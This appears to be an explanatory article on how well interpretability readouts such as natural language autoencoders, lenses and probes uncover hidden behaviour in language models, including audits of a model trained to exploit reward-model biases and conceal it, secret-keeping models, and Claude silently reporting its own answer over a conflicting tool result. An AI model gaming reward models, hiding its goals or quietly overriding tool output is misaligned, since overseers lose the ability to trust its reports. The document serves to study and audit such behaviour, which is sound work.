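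A readout has to be more reliable to confirm a hypothesis than to help choose which one to test. Suppose one hypothesis in 20 is true, and a readout supports 90% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, it supports 45 of the 50 true ones and 285 of the 950 false ones, so a hypothesis it supports has a 14% chance of being true. That is almost three times the original 5%, which makes the readout a good guide to what to test next, but treating its support as proof would usually be a mistake. The auditor in the study of secret-keeping models had to use the readout without further testing, because it had to guess at once and couldn't check what the readout showed.

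Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. They gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier result.

To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the question, and it contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. This result supports the main hypothesis with evidence from a different method.

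The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers think this means Claude detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph provides no evidence for or against this interpretation, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Auditing a model that exploits its graders

Researchers also formally tested the natural language autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal. Sam Marks and colleagues had designed this model in 2025 to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

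The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access to different combinations of conversation, training-data search, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. To succeed, its report had to establish that the target had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon; noticing odd behaviour was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand.

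Agents with the natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the reply, and found the behaviour labelled there as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea that connects them.

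Agents using plain text search did well when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents did worse with access to all the training data, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

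The choice of layer limits what this result shows about hidden states. The researchers trained both autoencoders at a layer just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had already located a feature for reward-model bias. A natural language autoencoder trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced explanations that mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

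The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its weights held what the target had learned about the Oxford study. When it read a state about chocolate in a recipe, the link to reward models could have come from those weights rather than from the state. An auditor may not mind, since the target does contain the knowledge and the audit succeeds either way. But the result doesn't establish that the target was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe. Training a verbalizer from a copy of Haiku that had never seen the documents, then having it read the same states, would help separate the two explanations.

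*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens gave similar hints in two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These words are easy to recognise as signs of the hidden behaviour once one knows what it is. Testing how often they would lead an investigator to discover it requires an auditor who doesn't already know the answer.

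### Known middle steps

Tests with known middle steps also show what a readout cannot express. Anthropic's Jacobian lens study used 126 prompts whose unspoken middle step was one to four tokens long. The lens found single-token steps well but did much worse as the steps got longer. The best it could show for "photosynthesis", for example, was "phot".

The researchers therefore built a "template lens" with a direction for each of about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote passages that stop just before a given word would appear, and the word's direction represents how hidden states at those points differ from the states that precede other words. This lens did about equally well however many tokens a step contained, which a test limited to single-token steps would not have shown. Like the tuned lens, however, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the middle step, and a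 test that checked only for the final answer would have counted this as a success.

### When two readouts agree

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared two readouts on two-step questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?", where the middle step is Justin Bieber. They trained a linear probe on one-step questions to predict the first token of the answer from the state at the end of the subject's name. They then applied the probe to the two-step questions, at the name in the question and again in the first step of the model's written reasoning. The other readout was a tuned lens, which they counted as finding the middle step if that step's first token ranked among the lens's top 100 at any layer.

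The two readouts gave the same verdict on 86% to 92% of questions. Most middle steps went undetected, so two tools can agree often just by detecting nothing. The table therefore compares the agreement between pairs of tools with the agreement from always giving the first tool's more common verdict. It also includes two other tasks from the study, in which the model multiplied two-digit numbers or answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint.

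| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle step: probe and tuned lens | 86% | 92% | 90% |
| Always the more common verdict | 70% | 89% | 84% |
| Multiplication: corruption test and attention patterns | 73% | 65% | 78% |
| Always the more common verdict | 62% | 66% | 60% |
| Hints: probe and change of answer | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Always the more common verdict | 62% | 86% | 61% |

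(The paper reports agreement for the best of three runs, while the more common verdicts come from averages over all three. For Llama's middle steps, its appendix implies a figure of at least 79% instead of 70%.)

On Qwen's two-step questions, the probe found the middle step in 11% of cases, so a tool that never found it would agree with the probe 89% of the time. The lens and the probe disagreed on about 8% of questions. Their agreement rate is therefore consistent with the lens confirming anywhere from about a third of the probe's findings to all of them, depending on how many of the disagreements were cases that only the probe detected.

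Agreement that a middle step is absent is especially weak evidence, because the tuned lens was the worst of three lenses at finding middle steps in Claude. A probe can also miss a step that the model stores differently in two-step questions than in the one-step questions used to train it. This is a problem because the study uses the probe's result as the reference for what the model did internally. In 32% to 54% of cases, the model's written reasoning included a middle step that the probe didn't find. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model used a shortcut in these cases, but the probe may have missed the step in some of them.

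The study's own intervention gives some reason for caution about the probe's verdicts. The researchers later trained the models to make their written reasoning match those verdicts. In Qwen, the match improved mostly on questions where the probe had found no middle step. Even before the training, replacing the middle step's hidden state with one from another question changed the output in 61% of the cases where the match later improved. This suggests that the middle step often mattered, although replacing a state can also change an answer just by disrupting the computation.

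The reference answers for multiplication are better because they come from an experiment. A model working out 62 × 79 writes 558 and 4,340, and then their sum. The researchers changed one of these two numbers and checked whether the sum changed to match, which would show that the model was adding the numbers it had written. The second tool measured the model's attention to those numbers. On Qwen, it agreed with the experiment no better than always assuming that the model added them.

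The probe and the second tool agreed most on the hint task, but their agreement was least informative there. The second tool recorded whether the hint changed the model's answer, which the probe had also been trained to predict. Hong and colleagues point out that the two are therefore not independent, and that the score measures only how well the probe reproduces its training label.

In the earlier example, support from one readout raised the chance that a hypothesis was true from 5% to 14%. Support from a second readout with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise it to 32%. If the second readout makes the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 14%. Two verbalizers that start as copies of the same model, or that learn from the same summaries, are likely to share many errors, so the chance would be closer to 14% than to 32%.

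Two quite different methods can agree on a description that contains false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong overall agreement between natural language autoencoder descriptions and sparse autoencoder features, even though many specific claims in the descriptions were inaccurate. They note that the features capture broader concepts than the descriptions do, so a feature for Korean history supports a description even if it names the wrong Korean king.

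### Whether planted secrets are easier to read

Planting a secret can leave traces that a natural fault might not. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods can read the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's hidden states. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft, for which they trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The hidden states became biased towards the secret, which made the readouts "unrealistically effective" on the secret word. For the final version, they added at least ten times as much unrelated data.

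AuditBench shows the same dependence on training. Averaged over all tools, agents identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained models with stronger training against it. Text completion probably did so well on the document-trained models because it resembles their training. A benchmark with only those models would have made most of the tools look useful.

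Planting a secret can also make it harder to read than a natural one. The secret-word model learned to avoid the token that a lens would be used to find, and a fault that arises by accident involves no such training. Readouts could therefore do better on natural faults than they do on these tests. The tests also show that the ranking of tools can depend on how the secret got into the model.

The answer key may also be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent could find a real fault and still fail because nobody had planted it.

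Claude's sudden replies in Russian were caused by faulty training data, a rare case where researchers could check the explanation for a fault that nobody had planted. But cases like this become known because the readout succeeded, and nobody knows how many faults the same descriptions missed.
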